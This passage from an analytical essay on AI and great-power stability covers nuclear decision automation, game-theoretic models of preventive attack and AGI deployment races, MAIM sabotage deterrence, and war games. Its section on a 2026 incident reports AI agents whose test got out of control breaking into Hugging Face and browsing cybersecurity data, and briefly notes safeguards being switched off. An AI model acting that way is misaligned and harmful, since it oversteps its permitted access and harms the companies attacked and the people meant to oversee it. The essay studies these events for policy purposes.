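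In 2010, an automatic five-second halt in trading of a widely used futures contract helped stop a fall in prices. An exchange can halt trading because it runs the market. Two navies have no one above them who can halt the fighting, so they would have to agree in advance on a way to stop it.

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that AI tools leave commanders less time to deliberate because they speed up the war itself, even though they may appear to give commanders more time. A government in a crisis often wants to show that it is determined but is holding fire for now. Johnson thinks such subtle signals will get lost when both sides manage the crisis at machine speed. Leaders also tend to think their rivals are more disciplined and centrally controlled than they really are, so they may mistake a drone's error for a decision by the rival government.

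The most serious danger comes from the links between conventional and nuclear forces, which often share satellites and communications. A cyberattack meant to blind an army could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Leaders who feared losing contact with their nuclear forces might use them while they still could. Horowitz, who is more sceptical about the danger overall, agrees that fear of a very fast conventional defeat could push states towards launch on warning or towards giving field commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

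### Horowitz's reply

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks many of these arguments assume that states will act against their own interests. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, and armies want weapons that work. He says AI is hard to test thoroughly, which is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. People also make deadly mistakes when tired, angry or badly trained, and software might prevent some of these mistakes. As for sudden defeat, nuclear planners already prepare for conventional wars that go badly.

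Horowitz's most important point concerns second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A leader confident of having it does not need to respond before the missiles land, and may have hours or days to respond effectively. Horowitz expects such states to take fewer risks with AI. He thinks states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, will be more tempted to automate.

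Horowitz also doubts that AI will soon expose retaliatory forces. Even after an attacker locates a mobile missile launcher, the launcher may move before a weapon reaches it. Tracking submarines would take enormous numbers of sensors, as well as better batteries and electronics. His forecast is much more cautious than OpenAI's thought experiment about undersea sensing. If he is wrong about the sensors, states that now feel secure would also come under pressure to decide quickly.

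Horowitz argues that both sides of the debate may be right at different times, not that AI will be safe. His reason is that people's confidence in a technology rarely matches how well it works. At first they trust it too much. In 2003, this automation bias contributed to Patriot missile crews firing on friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified. After accidents or disappointment, people may trust the technology too little even though it has improved. With enough experience, trust comes to match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

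In the sensor example, a president who trusted the sensor too much would take the first alarm to mean a 99 percent chance of attack, when the actual chance is 9 percent. A president with too little trust in AI might ignore a system that had correctly identified the alarm as false. More time would help neither president unless they knew how much to trust these systems.

The evidence for automation bias is fairly good. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did better at a monitoring task without an automated aid than with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were completely reliable. Petrov rejected Oko's warning, but an officer who has seen an AI system get thousands of routine cases right may find it harder to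 do the same.

It is less clear that people will learn in time how much to trust AI. Pilots learn when to trust an autopilot by flying often and seeing the results, but nobody gets that kind of practice with nuclear attacks. Frontier models also change quickly, and under the Pentagon's 30-day rule officers may get a new model before they have learned the weaknesses of the old one. Horowitz is writing about AI built for specific tasks, which armies may replace less often, so his argument is stronger for a launch detector than for a general-purpose model that advises a president.

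Neither Horowitz nor Johnson can point to a war that AI caused or prevented. Horowitz says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability, and Johnson calls his own arguments mostly deductive. Horowitz better explains when the danger should be greatest, but his account is not very reassuring if armies are now in the overconfident period.

### What armies use and what nuclear states promise

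Armies already use AI to help commanders understand what is happening. The American company Palantir sells software that combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. The Chinese military has developed a decision-support system called StarSee. According to press reports, analysts used AI tools in a recent crisis between India and Pakistan to interpret activity at Pakistani bases. If the reports are right, AI made that crisis safer by reducing the chance that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. But armies and their suppliers have reasons to advertise successes and hide failures, so outsiders cannot tell how often such tools mislead people.

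Horowitz writes that the United States, China, Britain and France have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. If Scott Bessent's November 2026 account is right, an agreement between Trump and Xi would extend that principle to all military decisions that use AI.

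Russia is a serious exception to Horowitz's expectation that states will avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a huge nuclear warhead. In theory, it could wait near a rival's coast for years.

Even if a country promises to keep a human in charge of the launch order, software could still detect an attack, name the attacker and rank the possible responses, and the president could have two minutes to choose one. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 went further than most such promises by committing the United States to human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. That covers interpreting the evidence of an attack as well as giving the order. But having an officer involved guarantees little if he has no time to question the software's conclusions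 or has learned not to question them.

### The week nobody knew who had attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the American company Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's later analysis put the start at 9 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

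Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that it did not know which model the system used, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not identify who was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents that day and admitted it publicly on 21 July.

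*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not know about the attack for several days while it was happening. Fortune (2026) reported that the company took a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. The analysis reconstructed what the attackers had done but could not show who was running them. Finding that out required information from OpenAI, which did not yet know there was anything to look for.

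If a government had needed to decide on 17 July, it would have known that a skilled and highly automated attacker had stolen credentials from an important AI company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's chief science officer told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and shown no interest in anything a human attacker could sell. That makes an ordinary criminal less likely and a foreign intelligence service more likely.

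An American model attacked Hugging Face, an American company, but an official in Washington might well have suspected China, whose companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models. Hugging Face itself thought the attacker might be using such a model. The only Chinese model known to have played a part was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the attack after the safeguards on American models had blocked the work. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) highlights the contrast between the American model's attack and the Chinese model's role in the defence.

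Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made the closest guess. Before OpenAI's admission, he said that the attack seemed to have come from a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026). But a government that accepted his guess would still not have known whether the laboratory had ordered the attack. The actual cause was a test that had got out of control, and an analyst who had not thought of that unusual explanation could not have found it by weighing the evidence for others.

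Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead. If Chinese officials had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was responsible, its executives could have sincerely said no. Four days later, they would have had to say that it was responsible but that nobody had intended the break-in. The officials would have had good reason to doubt both answers.

Even people with no stake in the rivalry disagreed about how far the attack was an accident. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that switching off a model's safeguards is a human decision. A Chinese official could make the same argument more forcefully. Delangue said he saw no malicious intent, but by then he had spent a day working with OpenAI. Rival governments would be much slower to open their records to each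 other. Even the two American companies at first gave materially different accounts of how the agents got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The week of uncertainty did little harm because nobody had to retaliate. Hugging Face could remove the intruder, repair its systems and wait. A government that found an unknown intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis might think it had only hours before it lost the ability to respond. The incident channel the United States and China agreed to set up in September could help an American president explain such an attack to Beijing, but only after someone in America had found out about it.

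## When does fear of falling behind become a reason to attack or to deploy early?

A government that expects an attack may strike first even though it would much prefer peace. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), with the example of an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad if the burglar left. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may be about to shoot only because he expects the householder to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

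Suppose that peace is worth $R$ to a leader, striking first is worth $F$, and suffering the first strike is worth $S$. If the leader thinks the rival will strike with probability $p$, waiting is worth $(1-p)R+pS$. Striking first is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{R-F}{R-S}$$

If $R$ is 0, $F$ is −20 and $S$ is −100, the threshold is 20 percent. If a new weapon reduces the losses from striking first and raises $F$ to −10, the threshold falls to 10 percent. A leader who put the chance of an attack at 15 percent would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though the rival had done nothing new.

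A leader may also attack because it worries that a frightened rival will. Suppose the leader's threshold for attacking is 20 percent, and it sees a 12 percent chance that the rival is bent on war. That alone is too low to justify an attack. But if the leader also sees a 10 percent chance that a peaceful rival would attack out of fear, the total is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.10, or about 21 percent, and the leader attacks. A rival that works this out has more reason to fear an attack.

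The threat of retaliation makes such attacks less likely. If the leader expected devastating retaliation, so that $F$ was −90, striking first would be the better choice only if its chance of being attacked was above 90 percent.

Leaders will also value peace less if they expect a rival to overtake them and dictate terms. If $R$ falls from 0 to −15 while $F$ stays at −20, the threshold drops from 20 percent to about 6 percent. If $R$ falls below −20, attacking is better than waiting even when the leader is certain that the rival has no plans to strike, so the motive is preventive rather than pre-emptive.

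### Promises that a stronger state would break

A rising state often cannot avert a preventive attack by promising not to abuse its future strength, because it has no way to bind itself to keep the promise once it is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon explained this in a 1995 article and called it a commitment problem.

Suppose two states divide something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. One of them is building AGI, so the other's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.7 this year to 0.2 next year. A war this year would give the winner all 200 and reduce each side's payoff by 10, so it is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining state.

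Both states would prefer a deal to a war. The rising state could offer the declining state all 100 this year and 40 next year, keeping 60 for itself, which is more than the 50 it could expect from fighting now. But next year the rising state could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 60. The declining state might then have to accept as little as 10. Even if the declining state received all 100 this year, peace would be worth only 110 to it, so it attacks.

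A smaller shift in power would not cause this war. If the declining state still had an even chance of winning next year, it could count on at least 40 then, and peace could be worth as much as 140. The danger comes from large shifts that happen faster than the two sides can adjust their bargain. Many people expect AGI to bring a shift of this kind.

States don't always attack when power shifts against them. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building one. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities, but President Johnson decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel did attack Iraq's reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

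### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state into preventive war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They concluded that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

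RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as reported by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, argues that the risk of preventive attack depends on how leaders expect power to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country's lead will last. If AGI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that falls behind has time to catch up.

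The finding about monopolies is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows that it works, and may have better weapons and less fear of retaliation. A rival without AGI has more to fear, but it would have to risk a war over a technology that might disappoint. However, the United States let its nuclear monopoly go in the 1940s instead of fighting a major war to keep it.

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, argues that the more thoroughly advisers convince government leaders that AI will transform the world, the more tempting a preventive attack becomes. Keeping leaders ignorant would also be risky, because they might then learn of a breakthrough in the middle of a crisis. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking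 great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong. A disarming first strike might be technically impossible, but a leader who thought a rival would soon be capable of one could still attack. Intelligence agencies would then have to study what the rival's leaders expect of AI as carefully as they study the rival's data centres.

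Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI programme:

- **Denial** makes the attack less likely to succeed. A state can harden its facilities, hide them or build spare ones.
- **Punishment** makes the attack more costly by threatening retaliation.
- **Inducement** makes peace more attractive, for example through openness or an agreement to share technology.

In Schelling's formula, denial and punishment both lower the attacker's $F$, while inducement raises its $R$. Starting from the 20 percent threshold, lowering $F$ to −50 would raise the threshold to 50 percent, while raising $R$ to 10 would raise it only to about 27 percent. But raising $R$ would also weaken a preventive motive, because a state that expects to share in its rival's success has less to fear from it. An offer to share that success faces the commitment problem again unless the rising state hands over something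 it cannot take back.

Threatening punishment is hardest when the victim may not know who attacked. A missile strike on a data centre would be obvious, but the owner might mistake software sabotage for an ordinary fault. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help to learn who had broken into its systems, and a state that sabotaged a rival would be unlikely to reveal that it was responsible.

### Games of sabotage

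*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models American and Chinese choices as a series of games. In the first, the two countries choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Both economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so each sabotages the other. Root then adds three features, each of which makes the competition worse: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike.

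Repeated play often helps rivals cooperate because each can punish the other's cheating later, so its effect here is surprising. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint could last over many rounds if AGI was unlikely to arrive soon. The results plausibly differ because later punishment deters little when a breakthrough could leave one side unable to punish the other.

Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and systems that don't do what their makers intend. These dangers give the two countries a common interest in stopping proliferation. By this account, fear of AGI itself could offset fear of the rival.

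### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a shared danger does not slow the race. Tan's model covers the last stage, when each of two states could deploy AGI. Deploying costs $I$. With probability $\pi$, the AGI does what its makers intend and produces a prize worth $V$. The state that comes second gets a share $s$ of the prize, and Tan expects $s$ to be close to zero. If the AGI goes wrong, both states lose $D$.

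A state that deploys first can therefore expect

$$(1-s)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

and a state that comes second can expect

$$s\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from disaster, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both expressions, so it drops out when a state compares them. Deploying first beats coming second whenever

$$V>\frac{I}{(1-2s)\pi}$$

But a state that considered only whether deployment was worth the risk would wait until

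$$V>\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-s)\pi}$$

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. A state in this range deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of working, deploying it costs 10, a disaster would cost each state 500, and the second state gets nothing. The suicide region then covers prize values from 12.5 to 137.5. If the prize is worth 100, the first state to deploy expects −30 and the second −100. Doubling the cost of disaster leaves the lower limit at 12.5 but raises the upper one to 262.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without delaying deployment. Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning serious accidents short of a catastrophe, will not slow the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs.

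States that trust their own safety work more than their rival's have an even stronger reason to deploy. Suppose one state thinks its AGI has an 85 percent chance of working and its rival's only 80 percent. It believes that deploying first would reduce the expected loss from disaster by 0.05 × 500 = 25, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy first even if AGI had no economic or military value. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. The people most worried about disaster may race hardest, and each side can believe it is the more careful one.

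This result requires each state to be certain that its rival will deploy if it does not. Tan assumes this because his model begins with the race already under way. But if the state has any doubt, the size of the disaster matters again. In the example with equal safety, neither state loses anything if both wait. Suppose the rival will deploy with probability $p$. Waiting is then worth −100$p$ and deploying is worth −30, so deploying is better only if $p$ is above 30 percent. This is Schelling's threshold with different numbers. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 500, the threshold would rise to 65 percent.

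A greater danger can therefore restrain both states as long as each thinks the other might also hold back. In 2026, OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, without a promise that its rivals would wait. This is a weak test because the pauses were short and no company thought it was giving up AGI by pausing.

Tan also predicts that monitoring will have different effects early and late in a race. Early on, perfect information is calming, because a state that can see its rival is years from deploying AGI has time to work on safety. Near the end, a lagging state may see that its rival is about to deploy and, fearing that it will lose everything, rush out an unsafe system first. Tan argues this in words and does not derive it from his equations, but it fits the threshold calculation. Monitoring pushes $p$ towards 100 percent if it reveals an imminent deployment, and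 would push $p$ down if it showed that the rival had stopped.

To prevent the final sprint, Tan would combine monitoring with a treaty that shares the prize. In the example, the second state would need a guaranteed share of about 48 percent to keep the race from causing deployment earlier than is best for both states together. Tan also proposes that whoever deploys first put up a bond and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The bond would have to equal twice what a disaster would cost each state. Tan admits that nobody could afford this for a global catastrophe, but thinks even a smaller bond would help.

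### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

A state far behind in the race may have no system to deploy early, but it could try to stop the leader instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning that possibility into a source of stability. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Following the reconstruction in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the argument runs roughly like this:

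1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others.
2. The major powers understand this, so they watch each other's AI projects closely.
3. A power that sees a rival getting close would rather sabotage the project than submit, and has the means to do so.
4. Every power knows this, so none will make an open bid for dominance.

The sabotage could start with cyberattacks and escalate to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this standoff to arise naturally, but they think states must work to keep it stable. They want rivals to communicate, verify each other's activities and develop ways to sabotage AI projects. They also want companies to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

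MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on what it believes a rival is about to achieve, whereas under nuclear mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack it can hardly fail to notice. MAIM therefore depends heavily on intelligence about rivals' progress.

According to AI Frontiers, the intelligence would probably not be good enough, because outsiders cannot easily see better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a capable model developed at much lower cost than comparable American ones. A state that relied on chip counts could miss such a breakthrough. It could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack.

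More spying might not solve the problem. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. The rival also has reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower. AI Frontiers notes that China may find monitoring easier because American laboratories have been lax about security, though Chinese companies reveal much about their models by publishing them.

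Hendrycks and colleagues call for ways to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody destroys a data centre that only serves consumers. They also think that spying on and sabotaging a rival's project would be relatively easy. Their argument is reasonable if superintelligence requires a huge training run at a few known sites. It is much weaker if the decisive advance comes from an algorithm, or if progress takes days and leaves almost no time to check a report before acting on it.

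Even a country with good intelligence on its rival would not know when to attack. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that AI progress offers no obvious threshold. A laboratory's models may improve every month without any event as recognisable as a nuclear test. CNAS divides the race into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and finally both do. But it warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved.

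The proposal suggests one possible red line, AI that improves itself with little human help, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "intelligence recursion". But companies already use AI for much of their research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model led 26 percent of the company's work on new AI, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. A rival would have to decide what percentage justified an attack, and could not measure it from outside.

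Mazarr also thinks the threat is not credible. A country would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in its rival's homeland, and he argues that neither the United States nor China could do that without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to block it altogether, so the threat gives both sides a reason to hurry. Mazarr had earlier criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), written with his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller.

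Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that not every attack would mean war. A state could start with sabotage rather than missiles, by corrupting a training run or damaging a power supply, and threaten to go further if the project continued. But limited sabotage may not be enough. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, and Iran replaced them and kept enriching. If an attack sets a project back by three months and the next one takes six months to prepare, the project will still move forward.

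In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but neither country has nuclear weapons. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, has said that American agencies should assess what intelligence would justify strikes on Chinese data centres, and that this assessment should include the risk of general war. If Chinese leaders believe such a strike is possible, they will want to hide or spread out their most important projects.

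According to Clark, the RAND study on preventive attack recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, because a state is less tempted to attack a programme it cannot destroy. This conflicts with MAIM, which is meant to produce restraint through the threat of sabotage and so needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. If companies follow RAND's advice, both preventive attack and that restraint become less likely.

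Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help with verification in the far future, when development may need fewer chips and fewer central sites. AI Frontiers objects that these tools don't exist and might arrive too late. Training one model across distant sites is also harder for the developer than training it in one place. For now, then, MAIM is more plausible against a single giant project than against several companies with many sites, which is what the United States has.

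The standoff might also involve more than two powers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading AI project, because Russia, unlike China, cannot compete in AI. An understanding between the United States and China about when to hold back would not bind Russia, and it could make matters worse if American officials blamed China for a Russian attack.

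The objections make MAIM look unreliable as a plan for keeping the peace, but it may still be a fair description of what frightened states would consider doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think preventive sabotage is very likely if one state makes a bid for dominance, while Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is unlikely. These views are closer than they seem, because states can sabotage each other for years without going to war.

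Mazarr's alternative combines mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Rivals would limit their most threatening steps, give each other reasons to believe they don't seek dominance, and make their own societies and forces harder to cripple. Restraint and assurance raise the value of peace in Schelling's formula, and resilience makes being attacked less disastrous. If $S$ improves from −100 to −40 while $R$ stays at 0 and $F$ at −20, the threshold for striking first rises from 20 to 50 percent.

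A state can start building resilience without its rival's agreement. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on resilience, without trying to win the race or slow it. The strategy is to make the AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter a rival's fast-changing military AI. This depends less than MAIM does on judging exactly how far a rival has progressed. But it would do little to prevent an accident with AGI itself, and some ways of countering a rival's forces could look like preparations to attack them.

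### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

MAIM and Tan's model both assume that the first state to control a sufficiently powerful AI could dominate its rivals. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that this is unlikely if the rivals have nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has a far larger arsenal and economy, but it has not been able to make North Korea disarm. Fearon sees no reason why an economy enlarged by AGI would help a state do much better.

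He compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its survival were at stake.

To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or to build a nearly perfect defence. The attack would be extremely difficult because the rival could use decoys and the attacker could not rehearse, and Fearon thinks the defence would be even harder. Even if AGI could stop every missile, a rival might smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put their missile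 submarines in large lakes on their own territory. Rivals could also protect their command systems from hacking by isolating them more strictly from outside networks.

Fearon accepts that nothing could protect a country from an AGI that could control its leaders' minds. But he objects to reasoning from imagined powers that nobody can rule out. He argues that if AGI really would be that powerful, racing to build it would make little sense, because no government could be trusted with it. In that case, he says, the sensible policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere.

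If Fearon is right, the shift in power behind the commitment problem is much smaller than it looks. In the earlier example, a nuclear arsenal that guaranteed the declining state at least 40 next year would make peace possible. The case for MAIM's first premise would also weaken, because a state that can already deter invasion doesn't need to bomb data centres to survive.

However, nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state values. Fearon allows that better targeting or cyberattacks could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. For example, China might use them to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, but there could be a dangerous period before defenders adapted.

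He also thinks that a panicked reaction is more likely than a planned nuclear attack. If AGI improved one side's chances in a first strike even slightly, the other side would hurry to protect its forces, perhaps by building more weapons or loosening control over them. In a severe crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike. This is Schelling's problem, and it can arise even if AGI never makes a disarming strike reliable. Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

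Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion but much less persuasive about the other dangers of AGI. He expects the technology to help small groups obtain biological and chemical weapons, and nuclear threats cannot easily deter such groups. He takes no firm position on AI systems that act on their own aims, so his argument gives no reason to discount the shared disaster in Tan's model. It does undermine Tan's assumption that the second state would lose everything.

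### Following closely behind

China may have less reason to attack or rush than models of a winner-takes-all race suggest, because it might prefer to follow the leader quickly. Chinese companies' AI models have usually trailed the leading American ones by months, and the companies can learn from what the American models show to be possible. CNAS found that AGI guides China's AI community less than it guides Silicon Valley. It also argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. A country that built AGI second could therefore lose little if it put the technology to use faster.

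This is an inference from China's behaviour, and Chinese leaders may change their minds if they come to think AGI is close. But the incentive to rush would be much weaker. In the example from Tan's model, with a prize worth 100 and a disaster worth −500, the first state had a reason to deploy if it saw more than a 30 percent chance that its rival would. If the state that came second could capture 40 percent of the prize, deploying first would be worth −62 and coming second −68. A state would then have a reason to rush only if it was about 91 percent sure that its rival would deploy.

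A strategy of following the leader works only if the follower can still catch up. American chip controls and defences against distillation aim to make it harder for Chinese companies to keep up, and followers can learn less from a laboratory that keeps its best models in-house. If AI also begins to speed up its own development, a six-month gap could become impossible to close. Chinese leaders would have more reason to fear second place if they saw that happening. A larger lead might give American companies time to be careful, as Amodei hopes, but it would also make sabotage more attractive to Beijing.

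## What have war games and simulated crises shown?

The models of pre-emption and early deployment depend heavily on what leaders believe about their rivals and how much they fear coming second. No government has yet seen a rival get close to AGI, so researchers have asked people to act out the situation. In a war game, players make decisions as governments, armies or companies while a crisis develops. A tabletop exercise is a shorter version that takes a few hours. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues) explains that in the more open-ended games, players say in ordinary language what they want to do, and adjudicators propose what happens next. An adjudicator who expects a race can therefore make one more likely in the game.

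### Forty-three races to AGI

The longest record of play comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise developed by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. Most games had eight to 12 players. Five had 20 to 60 and took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

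Players form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort between projects without knowing the others' choices, and it can keep its own choices secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. Research passes through four levels of technology, and the top level includes AGI. When a team deploys a system at that level, it rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe.

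Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. Companies told governments how important safety was and then neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the top level, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team invaded Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories.

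Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the teams had put effort into verification. At least one team usually cheated. Talks in the final turns mostly failed. In the games that went well, governments had usually coordinated, or players had paused before AGI to check that their systems were safe.

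In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy its most advanced system whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns, though many of the players knew a great deal about AI risk. Real executives have since behaved more cautiously. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, and Anthropic put off a training run. But both companies expected to have another chance, whereas a team that waits on the last turn of a game may lose. The game is therefore closer to the final sprint in Tan's model than to today's commercial competition.

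Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) goes too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to the adoption of unsafe technology, because the designers built much of the race into the rules. They gave each team its own conditions for victory, which could include military or cyber power. They made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, although they later found that the faster timetable had been fairly accurate. They also set up the game so that companies would outrun governments that failed to plan ahead, which helps explain why policy usually came too late.

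The record of the games is also thin. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then wrote the study. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Much of the rest comes from memory, so the study often uses phrases like "quite a few" and has few exact counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. However, 21 of the games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and most players were American or European. The portrayal is therefore better evidence of how Westerners who follow AI policy imagine the Chinese government than of what that government is like.

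Some of the game's lessons are useful even though it cannot show how likely a race is. The facilitators noticed that building up cyber power upset the balance more than building up conventional forces. They suspect this was because teams could acquire cyber power in secret, while everyone could see conventional forces grow. They also came to think that rivals would need an agreement guaranteeing that both democratic and non-democratic governments would survive the arrival of AGI. But they could not say what would stop the winner from breaking such an agreement, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

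### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises are much shorter and focus on how the American government would respond to a shock. Girven, who works on them at RAND, reported in late 2025 that the team had held 52 sessions in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis with two turns. In most accounts they play the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting. The participants hear intelligence reports, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and agree on what to recommend.

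The Two Moonshots scenario deals most directly with the race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. In the first turn, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have AGI already and asks the government for help.

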